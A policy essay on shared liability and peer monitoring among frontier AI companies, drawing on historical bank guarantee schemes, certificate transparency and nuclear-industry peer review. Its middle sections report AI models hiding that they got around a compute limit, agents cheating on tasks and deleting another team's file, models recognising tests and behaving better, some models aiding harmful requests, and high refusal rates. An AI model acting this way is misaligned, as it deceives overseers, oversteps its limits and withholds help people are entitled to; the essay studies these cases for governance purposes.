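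The New York fund paid its first three claims in full. Then four banks failed in 1841 with claims of more than $1.7 million, but the fund had only $572,000 available. Three more failed the following year. The state had to borrow nearly $1 million to pay the creditors, and some waited until 1847. Anyone who needed money sooner typically had to sell notes at a discount of 30% to 50%.

One member of the New York legislature had predicted part of the problem, warning that a fund would relax the "public scrutiny and watchfulness" that restrained careless bankers. Noteholders who expect to be repaid have less reason to avoid a risky bank. AI companies face less of this outside scrutiny to begin with, because most victims of a catastrophe would never have chosen to deal with the company that caused it. But a business customer that feared being sued over a faulty model might still choose a developer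 less carefully if it knew that other AI companies would help cover the developer's liability.

Weber (2011) concluded in *Bank Liability Insurance Schemes Before 1865* that these schemes controlled risk-taking best when members had a strong incentive to restrain each other and the power to do it. Weber thought Indiana's scheme did better than Ohio's because its members had more at stake. Ohio's scheme guaranteed only notes and spread the loss over more banks.

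On Weber's figures, the number of members mattered more than the type of debt guaranteed. If a failure cost each of Indiana's 12 surviving members 20% of its capital, the losses would total 2.4 times an average member's capital. Split among 32 survivors, as in Ohio, the same total would cost each member 7.5% of its capital. Ohio's narrower guarantee accounts for the remaining drop to 5%. This calculation treats all banks as average, which they were not. If the same arithmetic applied to AI, expanding a scheme from six companies to twenty would cut each company's exposure to an accident by almost three quarters.

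Indiana's guarantee didn't prevent its banks from suspending payment in gold and silver during the panic of 1837, when nearly every bank in the country did so. In the other schemes, banks failed about as often as comparable uninsured banks, or somewhat more often. Iowa's scheme lasted only seven years, which is too short to show much. So the strongest evidence that liable peers keep each other out of trouble comes from 13 banks in Indiana.

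### Evidence that the guarantees increased risk

*Liability Insurance, Extended Liability, Branching, and Financial Stability* (Goodspeed, 2017) reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Because states that adopted guarantees may have differed from other states in ways that also affected their banks, Goodspeed compared banks in neighbouring counties on opposite sides of state borders. The study used records of 972 banks between 1794 and 1863.

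Each additional year a bank spent under a mutual guarantee of all its debts was associated with a 1.2 percentage point higher probability of failure. Where the guarantee covered only notes, each additional year was associated with a 2.2 point higher probability of failure during the panic of 1857. Banks that had been in mutual schemes longer also held less cash relative to their debts, and those with only their notes guaranteed borrowed more relative to their capital.

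These results appear to conflict with earlier findings. Weber found no failures in Indiana, the only state with a mutual guarantee of all debts, and Golembe and Warburton reported none among Ohio's insured banks in the panic of 1857. The results probably differ because Goodspeed counts a bank as failed when it stops making loans. A bank that closed in an orderly way or reorganised under a new charter could meet that definition without leaving anyone unpaid. Indiana replaced its original state bank with a successor in the mid-1850s, so some of its "failures" may have been of this kind. Fewer than 800 of the roughly 34,000 observations come from banks with a mutual guarantee, so a few such cases could affect the results.

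The findings on cash and borrowing are harder to dismiss because they don't depend on what counts as a failure. They suggest that members of a mutual scheme may have grown bolder with time. Another of Goodspeed's results fits that reading, since being covered in 1837, for however long, was associated with a 7.9-point lower probability of failure in that year's panic. Perhaps the banks watched each other closely at first and then relaxed. If so, the success of peer monitoring among AI companies in its first year would be weak evidence that it would still work in its tenth.

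Other historians of banking also disagree about how well mutual schemes worked. Goodspeed notes that Charles Calomiris, like Weber, found schemes whose members monitored each other more effective than state-run funds. Hartley, an economist at Mount Holyoke College, argues that a closer look at the schemes in Indiana, Ohio and Iowa casts doubt on their success.

Goodspeed found better results for "double liability", which made a failed bank's shareholders liable rather than other banks. The shareholders could lose their investment and then have to pay roughly the same amount again. The longer a state had this rule, the less likely its banks were to fail and the less they borrowed relative to their capital. A similar rule for AI would send the first part of a company's unpaid bill to the investors who chose the company and profited from it. Their money would run out long before a $16 trillion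 bill was paid, so shared liability could still apply to the rest. But a careless company's owners are better placed than its competitors to change its behaviour.

### Do AI companies have what Indiana's banks had?

The industry is certainly small enough, because an accident at one of the accord's signatories would leave only five others to split the bill. Whether the bill would be large enough to make them monitor one another depends on the size of the disaster. If each company is worth $1 trillion, each of the five would have to owe $200 billion to match the 20% exposure of an Indiana bank, so the company at fault would have to leave $1 trillion unpaid. A disaster the size of Hurricane Katrina would cost each of them at most $25 billion, or 2.5% of its value, which is half the exposure of an Ohio bank.

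At the other extreme, a $16 trillion disaster would bankrupt all six companies and still leave most of the damage unpaid. Once a company expects to lose everything, a larger bill gives it no further reason to monitor. Friedman's rule would therefore encourage monitoring most when the potential damage falls between these extremes. Disasters of that size could still justify a great deal of monitoring, but managers would have to take seriously an event that none of them has seen, whereas Indiana's bankers had seen other banks fail.

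The company that most needs watching may also be the least willing to be watched. A small, reckless developer that owes only 3% of any shared bill, for example, would gain little from inspecting the other companies, so it would have little reason to agree to mutual inspection. It also can't lose more than it owns. Under Friedman's proposal, the others could offer it free safety tools or cheaper insurance, and could perhaps refuse to do business with it, but they could not make it open its records.

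Indiana's banks had that power because the legislature gave it to them. An equivalent for AI would be a board that included people from rival companies and could halt the training or release of a dangerous model. Many people would object that Google could then use a safety rule to delay an OpenAI product. That risk was probably smaller in Indiana, where a bank stood to lose from another bank's failure without sharing in its profits, and where most of a bank's customers lived nearby. AI companies sell to the same customers around the world, so they could win business from a rival they had stopped.

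Coverage also matters. From 1834 to 1851, every bank in Indiana belonged to the state system, so a member could not leave and keep banking under easier rules. New York's fund shrank from 91 banks in 1839 to two in 1865, because the state let new "free banks" deposit bonds as security for their notes instead of joining. The AI accord is closer to New York's fund than to Indiana's system, because it has serious competitors outside it and its signatories are free to leave. A law could compel American companies to stay in a shared-liability scheme, but it would have much less power over a developer abroad.

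Finally, the Indiana board could count what it was looking for. Monthly figures for loans, notes and cash gave it an early warning, and an examiner could check the reported cash against what was in the vault. An AI company has no similar figure for the chance that its next model will help someone build a weapon, so a rival that could owe billions for that model may still not know what information to request.

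In 2010, Clement suggested making America's largest banks liable for each other's losses, but called the idea provocative and implausible. Shared liability is in one way easier to imagine among AI companies, because there are fewer of them and some already fear disasters that none could pay for alone. But they would take on much more uncertain debts than the banks would, with much poorer information.

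### Private deals or a public body

Thomas objects that shared liability would recreate a self-regulatory organisation through private bargaining. If six companies owe each other's damages, they will have to agree on standards, inspections and penalties. A self-regulatory organisation also sets these, but it does so under a law, with rules that the government approves and the public can comment on. Companies that negotiated one-on-one could settle them in private, with nobody representing the people their models might harm.

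Thomas also argues that shared liability can't deal with moral hazard without a complicated insurance system, and doubts that payments after a catastrophe help much when the harm can't be undone.

Friedman's article partly answers Thomas's, though it came out six months earlier. An exhaustion threshold can work without insurance or tiers of cover, because a court can establish that the company at fault has no money left and divide the rest of the bill. The liability is also meant to change companies' behaviour before an accident, because they fear having to pay. Friedman prefers private arrangements because the companies understand their technology better than regulators do and can revise an agreement faster than a government can revise a rule.

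Friedman's article suggests exempting safety agreements from competition law if necessary, but does not require the companies to publish those agreements or let the public comment on them. Without those requirements, the exemption could protect a group that agreed, for example, that none of its members needed to run an expensive test. Shared liability would make such a deal riskier for the companies, but Stiglitz's work on neighbours who cosign each other's loans showed that people who are liable for each other may still choose to take a risk together if the potential returns are high enough.

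The banking record supports Thomas on this point. The 1834 law that created Indiana's system also created the board, gave it power over the banks and put five of the legislature's appointees on it. The banks didn't work out their inspection rights among themselves after learning that they would have to pay for each other. Friedman says shared liability is compatible with most other kinds of regulation, so one law could create both shared liability and a board for AI companies. The companies' representatives would bring technical knowledge and a financial reason to use it, and the public members could ask why a test had been dropped.

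## Observability: what AI companies can see of one another

An AI company checking a rival would see much less than Indiana's bank examiners did. It could read the rival's published documents and test its released models, but only insiders can see how the rival trains its models, how its staff use them, how well it protects them from theft, and what the unreleased ones can do.

### Which promises a rival can check

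| What the company promises | Who can check | How | What a rival still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| To publish a safety framework and test results | Anyone | Read the documents and compare versions | Whether the company ran the tests as described |
| To release only models that refuse to help with weapons and don't cheat on tasks | Any customer | Give the model requests and tasks, and study what it does | How the model behaves inside the company, or when it doesn't suspect a test |
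| To test models during training, control how staff use them, protect them from theft and hold back dangerous ones | Insiders only | Read internal records, question staff and inspect systems | Almost everything |

Most of the White House accord's requirements belong in the last row. The exceptions are steps such as hiring an auditor or forming a board committee, which companies tend to announce.

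The companies' recent deals with outside evaluators indicate how much customers don't see. OpenAI will show four organisations source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved copies of models from different stages of training, depending on the assessment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Even METR, a nonprofit whose staff have employee-level access at Anthropic, can't see customer data or model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. A competitor would presumably get less access than these evaluators.

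Companies also cannot check a rival's promise about how its model behaves until the rival releases the model. According to the commentary *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei has written that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. No rival could test it as a customer during those four months.

### Breaches that show up in documents

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, compares AI companies' safety policies with what the companies publish when they release a model. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (Gallagher) describes several breaches that the group believes it found this way.

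In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "High" for cybersecurity capability. Midas argued that under OpenAI's safety framework this rating required safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. OpenAI announced in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

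OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The company said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, thought the wording was clear. The two sides agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about what the rule meant, and no independent body had the authority to decide.

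The Google case took more investigation. On 12 February 2026, Google updated "Deep Think", a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises a new evaluation when an update materially improves performance. A spokesperson told Midas that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later said Google had also done further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which made Midas suspect that Deep Think had already been running on the new model.

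Midas could only suspect this, but a rival's engineers could have made a better guess because they know roughly how much a model's score can rise without new training. This is one way peers might add to the work of watchdogs, even when both read the same public documents.

xAI had made things easier for outsiders by setting a number. Its framework of August 2025 ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI's defence was that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Even a precise limit left room for an argument about its scope, but anyone can see that 71.9 is more than 50.

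A company can also write a document that is easy to comply with. California requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. According to Gallagher, Anthropic wrote a separate, thinner framework for this purpose that attached no binding safeguards to its risk levels. An auditor who checked Anthropic against that document would probably find no breach.

These accounts of the companies' replies come from Midas, which wants stricter rules, but other groups have read the public record similarly. The Future of Life Institute concluded in July 2026 that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments, and gave none of them a grade above C+, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

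### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's released models, and both published their results on 27 August. Anthropic's report is *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), and OpenAI's is cited here as OpenAI (2025).

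Each company used the other's public API, the interface through which software developers pay to use a model. Each also relaxed for the other some of the safety filters that sit outside the model, because they would have blocked many of the test questions. Neither would have done this for an ordinary customer. The companies tested only released models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

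OpenAI had more access in one respect, because it could read the reasoning that the Claude models wrote out before answering. It published examples in which Opus 4 looked for ways to avoid admitting that it had got around a limit on computing use. Bowman and colleagues could not use any test that relied on the private reasoning of OpenAI's models.

In Anthropic's most labour-intensive test, a version of Claude played users in long simulated conversations. Claude then scored the conversations, usually without knowing which model had taken part. Each misuse score was an average over about 1,250 conversations. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with clearly harmful tasks, such as planning a terrorist attack or making methamphetamine, more than Anthropic expected, often after a simple, direct request. o3 matched or outperformed Anthropic's own models on most tests. Every model except o3 had some trouble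 with sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user.

OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at keeping to their original instructions when users tried to override them, but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. On factual questions without web access, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered far more often and made up more facts. OpenAI also ran each model 100 times through each of 13 scenarios designed to tempt it into misbehaving and lying about it. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of such behaviour, and overall the two companies' models were almost the same.

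Both companies warned against using these results to rank the models. Anthropic had built its test software for Claude, which is almost certainly why GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with the software's tools in about 6% of conversations. OpenAI had developed most of its 13 scenarios against its own smaller models. In one jailbreak test, Claude did as well as o3 once OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader. A less scrupulous rival could have published the uncorrected score. OpenAI and Anthropic reduced this danger by exchanging results before publishing them.

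Neither company was checking whether the other had kept its promises. Anthropic did not learn, for example, whether OpenAI had followed its own safety framework before releasing o3. But if a shared standard had required released models to refuse to help plan terrorist attacks, Anthropic's tests could have produced strong evidence of a breach within weeks, without anyone visiting OpenAI's offices. Anthropic had tested the models with some filters relaxed, however, so OpenAI could still have replied that its filters would have stopped the request in practice.

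Bowman and colleagues expected such exchanges to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing, because they take a lot of organising and require expertise in unfamiliar models. They thought publishing tests for anyone to use might work better on a large scale.

### The second round that didn't happen

The two companies came close to a more formal arrangement in 2026, The Information reported in September in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, the agreement would have been legally binding. It would have given each company API access to the other's commercial models and barred both from keeping the other's data. A Chinese summary, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, added that the talks took place earlier in the year and that the deal excluded unreleased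 models.

Rai described the negotiations as continuing. But Ehsan (2026), citing a podcast's summary of the reporting, wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the companies had reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons.

Ehsan suggested some reasons why a company might back out. A tester learns where a rival's model is weak, which is commercially valuable. It could also use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation (distillation). And a written warning from a rival could become evidence in court if the company released the model anyway. Musk, who had floated a similar idea for cross-testing, said the liability "would be enormous". That risk would make a rival's warning hard to ignore, but it also gives a company a good reason not to ask for one.

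The deal would have added less to what the companies can see of one another than the headlines implied, because it covered only commercial models, which each company can already use as a paying customer. Its main benefits would probably have been a clear legal right to test those models and an obligation to keep testing them.

### Test results that anyone can use

Companies may not need to test each other's released models themselves. On 1 December 2026, the AI security firm Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how models behave on its safety tests. It covers 17 benchmarks, including resistance to requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and has reports on 78 models. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that they don't end up in models' training data.

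One benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

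The six signatories of the accord have not agreed on a limit for cheating on this benchmark, so Neon's score may embarrass Google but does not breach any agreement. If they had agreed that no released agent may cheat in more than 5% of runs, all of them could see, without spending anything, that Astra had passed and Neon had failed.

A public tracker also eases the free-rider problem, because one organisation does the work for everybody. Gray Swan doesn't compete with Google to sell frontier models, so it has less to gain than OpenAI from falsely accusing Google. But the private questions make it harder for a company to show that a bad score was unfair.

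### When an alarm is wrong

Even a fairly good test can produce mostly false alarms if breaches are rare. Suppose 5% of companies are in breach of a standard. A test catches 70% of breaches but also wrongly flags 10% of the companies that comply. In 1,000 checks, there will be 50 breaches, and the test will catch 35 of them. It will also flag 95 of the 950 compliant companies. That makes 130 alarms, of which only 35 are right:

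35 ÷ (35 + 95) ≈ 27%

An alarm is a good reason to look more closely, since it raises the chance of a breach from 5% to 27%. But a company that publicly accused a peer after every alarm would be wrong almost three times out of four.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Chance that an alarm is right | Chance that a company with a clean result is in breach |
|---|---|---|
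| As above | 27% | 1.7% |
| The test wrongly flags 1% of compliant companies, not 10% | 79% | 1.6% |
| 30% of companies are in breach, not 5% | 75% | 12.5% |
| The test catches 20% of breaches, not 70% | 10% | 4.5% |

Even with only six companies, false alarms would be common. If all six comply and each takes the test once, there is a 47% chance that it will wrongly flag at least one of them. If they take it every quarter, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 92%, so the companies would probably stop trusting the scheme long before it caught anyone breaking the standard.

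A second test helps a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If a company fails two such tests, the chance that it is in breach rises to 72%. Repeating the same test with the same automatic grader would add much less, because the grader might make the same mistake again. Checking the company's internal records would be a better follow-up, since a faulty grader wouldn't affect them.

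But competitors may have little interest in following up on an initial alarm. A company could instead leak it to win customers, or use it to justify relaxing its own safeguards under a clause like OpenAI's. That clause did require OpenAI to confirm the facts first, and a shared standard would need the same rule for accusations.

Clean results can be misleading too. In the 2025 exercise, OpenAI noticed that reasoning models sometimes concluded, unprompted, that their alignment was being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. If this cut the share of breaches that the test catches from 70% to 20%, as in the last row of the table, a rival that saw a clean result would lower its estimate of the chance of a breach only from 5% to 4.5%.

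### A delay that rivals can't confirm

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the initial stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted the time to improve its security and the model's alignment, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

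If other companies believed this, some might feel able to slow down too. But *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. Anthropic also decides for itself when the safety work is good enough.

The best public evidence for the delay is a document Anthropic filed on 26 October, before its shares went on sale. In it, Anthropic told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". A company can face legal penalties for a false statement in such a filing, so Anthropic very likely did postpone something. But investors could not check whether it would have been ready to start in November.

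OpenAI could wait to see when Anthropic releases the model, but the timing would be inconclusive. A late release might be due to a failed training run or a shortage of chips, and an early one might mean training went faster than planned. Google may be able to see more because it supplies computing power to Anthropic, but heavy use of the chips wouldn't by itself show whether Anthropic was pretraining a new model or running an old one for customers.

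Anthropic made another promise that is even harder to check. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable, though safety and security research are exempt. To check this, a rival would need to know when training finished, who used the model in the following two weeks and what they used it for. METR's staff could perhaps find out, but the other companies would then be relying on METR's word rather than their own observations.

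### How web browsers caught bad certificates

Web security had a similar problem and largely solved it with public logs. When someone visits their bank's website, the browser checks a digital certificate to confirm that the site belongs to the bank. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates. Browsers trust dozens of them, and any of them can generally issue a certificate for any website, so one careless authority can endanger the whole web.

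In 2011, hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and created a false certificate for Google's websites. Someone then used it to spy on Gmail users in Iran. Google had not requested the certificate and had no routine way to find out it existed.

Google's engineers responded by designing Certificate Transparency, which they published in 2013. It works as follows:

1. Before it issues a certificate, an authority submits the details to public logs, which several organisations run.
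2. Each log returns a signed and dated promise to add the entry, usually within a day.
3. The authority attaches these promises to the certificate. Chrome and Safari reject new certificates that lack them, a rule both introduced in 2018.
4. Website owners search the logs, or pay someone to search them, for certificates in their name that they didn't order.

The logs also use cryptography to link their entries, so outsiders can detect it if the operator of a log deletes or changes one.

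This arrangement avoids most false alarms, because a website's owner usually knows whether it ordered a certificate. It also discourages authorities from skipping the log, because major browsers won't accept a certificate that isn't in it.

In September 2015, Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that it had not requested. It came from Thawte, a brand owned by Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities. Symantec said employees had created it as a test, and reported 23 such certificates in total. Google said it found more within a few minutes of checking the logs. Symantec looked again and found another 164 certificates for 76 real domains, and 2,458 for unregistered domains.

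Google then required Symantec to log every new certificate. In early 2017, an independent researcher used the logs to find another batch of improper ones. Google decided later that year to phase out Chrome's trust in Symantec's certificates, and Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert. By late 2018, Chrome no longer accepted certificates from Symantec's old system.

The case against Entrust, another large authority, relied more on incident reports. Browser makers expect authorities to report their mistakes on a public forum, where researchers and competitors' employees can question them. In June 2024, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates by default, citing years of compliance failures and unmet promises to improve. Mozilla made a similar decision for Firefox a month later. Because log entries are dated, Chrome could reject certificates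 logged after a cut-off that autumn and still accept older ones, which gave Entrust's customers time to switch.

### What AI companies could log

| Log entry | What others could check | What competitors would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Every version of a safety framework or test report | Whether the company quietly changed a promise or a result | Very little, since the documents are already public |
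| A fingerprint of each test plan or training schedule | Whether the plan that a reviewer later sees is the original one | That a plan exists, and when the company made it |
| Computing use in large data centres | Whether a large training run might have taken place | The timing and rough size of the next model |
| Reports of incidents and flaws | When the company learned of a problem and how long it took to fix | Weaknesses in the model, perhaps before the company has fixed them |

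A fingerprint here is a short code calculated from a document. The code doesn't reveal the document, but anyone who sees the document later can check it against the code to confirm that it hasn't changed. Anthropic could have logged a fingerprint of its training schedule in the summer of 2026 and shown the schedule to a trusted reviewer in December. This would have proved that the November date was in an earlier plan, though not that Anthropic could have met it. The log would need to allow only one current schedule per model, or a company could enter several and later reveal whichever suited it.

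Data on computing use would be more informative and more sensitive. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests that auditors could receive detailed but anonymised usage reports from the largest data centres. One method would be to send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, not what it is computing. But chips are also busy when they serve customers, so this method could produce many false alarms.

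If competitors could see these figures, they could infer that a rival had begun a big training run and plan their own releases around it. A neutral body could hold the detailed records and publish only totals, several months later, with whatever further protection trade-secret law requires. Delayed totals would help companies check past promises, but they would be less useful to a company that wanted to know in December whether Anthropic was really waiting until January.

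An AI log would also need something like the browsers' refusal to accept unlogged certificates. Belfield proposed that governments allow companies to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they follow the rules. Cloud providers could similarly refuse to host a large training run that wasn't in the log. This check would be weakest for Google, which designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centres, and so would have to enforce the rule on itself.

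Incident reports are probably the best place to start. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems and a centre that would pass each report to every affected company. At present, researchers who find a flaw often tell nobody, or only one of the developers whose models have it. If the centre also kept a dated log, everyone could see how quickly each company responded. The centre could keep the technical details secret until the companies had fixed the flaw.

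The log should work well for flaws found by outsiders. A researcher who reports a jailbreak can complain if the report never appears in the log, much as Google could spot a certificate that it hadn't ordered. But an accident during internal testing may have no outside witness. If the company leaves it out of the log, its rivals may never hear about it unless an employee speaks up or the company lets an outsider read its records.

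## Inspection by peers: how nuclear operators and airlines review one another

The owners of American nuclear power stations let engineers from other companies into their control rooms to watch the staff at work. The visitors help grade the plant, the grade goes to the owner's chief executive, and a bad one can raise the owner's insurance premiums. The owners run these reviews through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit body that they founded in 1979 and still fund. INPO's reviewers see how other companies work from the inside, a view that AI companies do not have of one another. After 47 years, there is a fair amount of evidence about what the reviewers catch and what they miss.

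### The accident that started it

About 18 months before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had almost the same one. Devanney, a blogger who wants inspectors to answer to insurers instead of plant owners, tells the story. The shift supervisor went against the official training, worked out what was happening and prevented any damage to the reactor. Nobody passed the lesson on to other plants. In March 1979, the operators at Three Mile Island didn't realise that they only had to isolate a stuck-open safety valve, and part of the reactor core melted.

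A panel appointed by President Jimmy Carter recommended an industry body to raise operating standards (Claims Journal, 2010). The utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in the same year as the recommendation, though no law required it. *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis, 2015), written by a former head of INPO, gives much of the credit to W. S. Lee, a Duke Power executive, and to an ultimatum that every nuclear utility had to join. They all did, and every American utility with a nuclear plant is still a member.

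In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees gave the first detailed account of INPO and judged it a surprising success. The title refers to the utilities' discovery that an accident at any plant could ruin all of them. Ellis counts 97 cancelled plants and billions of dollars in lost capital, although some of those projects were in trouble before the Three Mile Island accident.

The same fear can make companies hide safety information. After the accident, the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, and damaging evidence about both companies began to come out. Other plant owners then pressed for a settlement, and the case ended abruptly. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring frontier AI, recounts this episode as a sign that the utilities had started to police each other. The episode also shows them protecting their shared reputation by keeping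 safety information from the public.

### What reactor owners owe each other

The Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 and amended in 1975, makes reactor owners pay for one another's accidents up to a limit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, gives the figures for July 2025 in its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Each site carries $500 million of ordinary liability insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners split the rest, up to about $158 million for each reactor they own. These payments are called "retrospective premiums" because owners pay them only after an accident.

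Suppose an accident does $5 billion of damage. The site's own insurance covers the first $500 million. The owners of the 95 reactors in the pool then split the other $4.5 billion, at about $47 million a reactor. A company with ten reactors would owe about $470 million for an accident at another company's plant. The site's insurance and the pool can together pay at most $15.5 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), and a 5% surcharge on the owners' premiums would raise that to a little over $16 billion. If the money ran out, Congress would have to decide whether to provide more.

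Congress introduced retrospective premiums for nuclear utilities in 1975. This arrangement closely resembles Friedman's proposal for AI companies, but it didn't lead the utilities to monitor each other. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that they created no effective self-regulatory body until the Three Mile Island accident four years later.

The other reactor owners never had to contribute premiums after Three Mile Island. Insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, and the first layer of insurance held $140 million at the time. Devanney thinks the accident made the owners realize that they insured one another. Perhaps it did, but their actual losses came from frightened voters and stricter regulators. The potential bill was also much smaller in the 1970s, and one of today's size might have got their attention sooner.

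A second kind of insurance gives INPO most of its power over its members. Since Three Mile Island, the NRC has required each site to carry at least $1.06 billion of cover for stabilising and cleaning up its own reactor after an accident. The only insurer that sells this cover, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), is a mutual owned by the utilities, and it insures only INPO members. Although INPO membership is voluntary, a utility that left would lose insurance it needs in order to operate.

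NEIL also uses INPO's inspections to set premiums, so the owner of a badly run plant can pay more every year, well before any accident. By contrast, owners pay a retrospective premium only after an accident, and careful owners pay as much as careless ones.

### What happens on a visit

Ellis compares INPO's evaluation to an open-book quiz, since the plants know the criteria, which INPO and the utilities wrote together. The evaluation team consists of INPO staff and "peer evaluators", experienced people on loan from other utilities. When INPO reviews a utility's head office, it may also bring executives from other companies as advisers.

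The evaluators spend much of their time watching people work. They compare what they see with a written objective, record a finding and recommend a change. One objective in the 1980s was that managers should monitor and assess work at the station. At a plant where managers rarely did this, the evaluators recommended that they watch operations and maintenance more often. Other objectives covered the behaviour of control-room staff, maintenance and radiation protection.

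The team presents its findings to the owner's chief executive at an exit meeting. INPO also gives the plant an overall grade, the worst of which was a 5 in the 1980s. A plant with a poor grade could expect a smaller team to return within months to check on progress, and the next full evaluation to come early.

Chief executives meet several times a year, and they must attend the meeting where INPO discusses its evaluations. Those with poor plants have to explain to the others what went wrong and how they will fix it. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, told Claims Journal, "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately." Morris also admitted that he knew more about the company's two nuclear reactors than about its coal plants.

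INPO keeps its grades and reports from the public, so managers have less reason to hide problems from its reviewers, and INPO can be blunter. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, calls the process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". One reader of Devanney's blog recalled disliking INPO's inspections at least as much as the NRC's, but going to great lengths to please INPO while being willing to fight the NRC.

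Because of this secrecy, people living near a badly run plant don't learn what its competitors know about it. The secrecy also lets a chief executive who can tolerate the disapproval of other chief executives get away with doing very little, at least for a while.

### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric's chief executive put up with the situation at the company's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for three years. In January 1988 Zack Pate, president of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), sent a committee of the company's board a confidential 12-page letter about what INPO had found there. Pate asked the company to show the letter to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Austin, the company's president, forwarded it with a covering note that accepted responsibility, and the NRC later released both documents (Austin, 1988).

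INPO first told the company's top two executives that performance was declining after an evaluation in December 1984. It said that managers and supervisors were unwilling to confront staff who fell short, and that many of the problems were old. A year later it gave Peach Bottom a grade of 5. The executives were so defensive at the exit meeting that Pate sent the chief executive a special letter. In April 1986, Pate went to Philadelphia to raise an incident in which operators had mishandled the control rods. Other plants had already had similar incidents, but nobody had trained Peach Bottom's operators on them. In November 1986, INPO found some improvement and changed the grade from 5 to the better grade of 4.

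On 31 March 1987, the NRC shut the plant down because operators had been sleeping on shift. Witnesses told the company's investigators that nearly all the control-room operators had dozed or stopped paying attention at some point in the previous months. They also described video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

Six General Electric engineers, not INPO, discovered this after the company put them on the shifts to make the operators more professional. They complained to management without result, then went to the NRC.

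INPO's reviewers had recognised the underlying problem, weak supervision, more than two years before the shutdown. But they didn't find that operators were sleeping on duty, and they raised the plant's grade less than five months before the NRC closed it. The General Electric engineers were there every night, whereas INPO's teams only visited, and operators presumably stay awake while a team is watching them. An AI model may behave better when it recognises a test for much the same reason.

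The executives continued to resist INPO's criticism even after the shutdown. INPO returned the grade to 5 in September 1987. At a meeting the next month, the chief executive asked the team, in effect, why it was raising all these problems when the company had just reorganised. In December, the company refused to let INPO see the investigation file and agreed only after a long argument.

So Pate went over their heads and told the board, in the January letter, that the company had removed operators and plant managers from their jobs but had held nobody at head office accountable. He asked that copies go to every director, the plant's co-owners, the NRC and NEIL, which already received INPO's evaluations of the company's plants. The chief executive and the chief operating officer soon lost their jobs. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, which draws on Rees, says INPO arranged this by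 leaking damaging information to the NRC, but the covering note suggests that the letter, at least, was sent through more formal channels.

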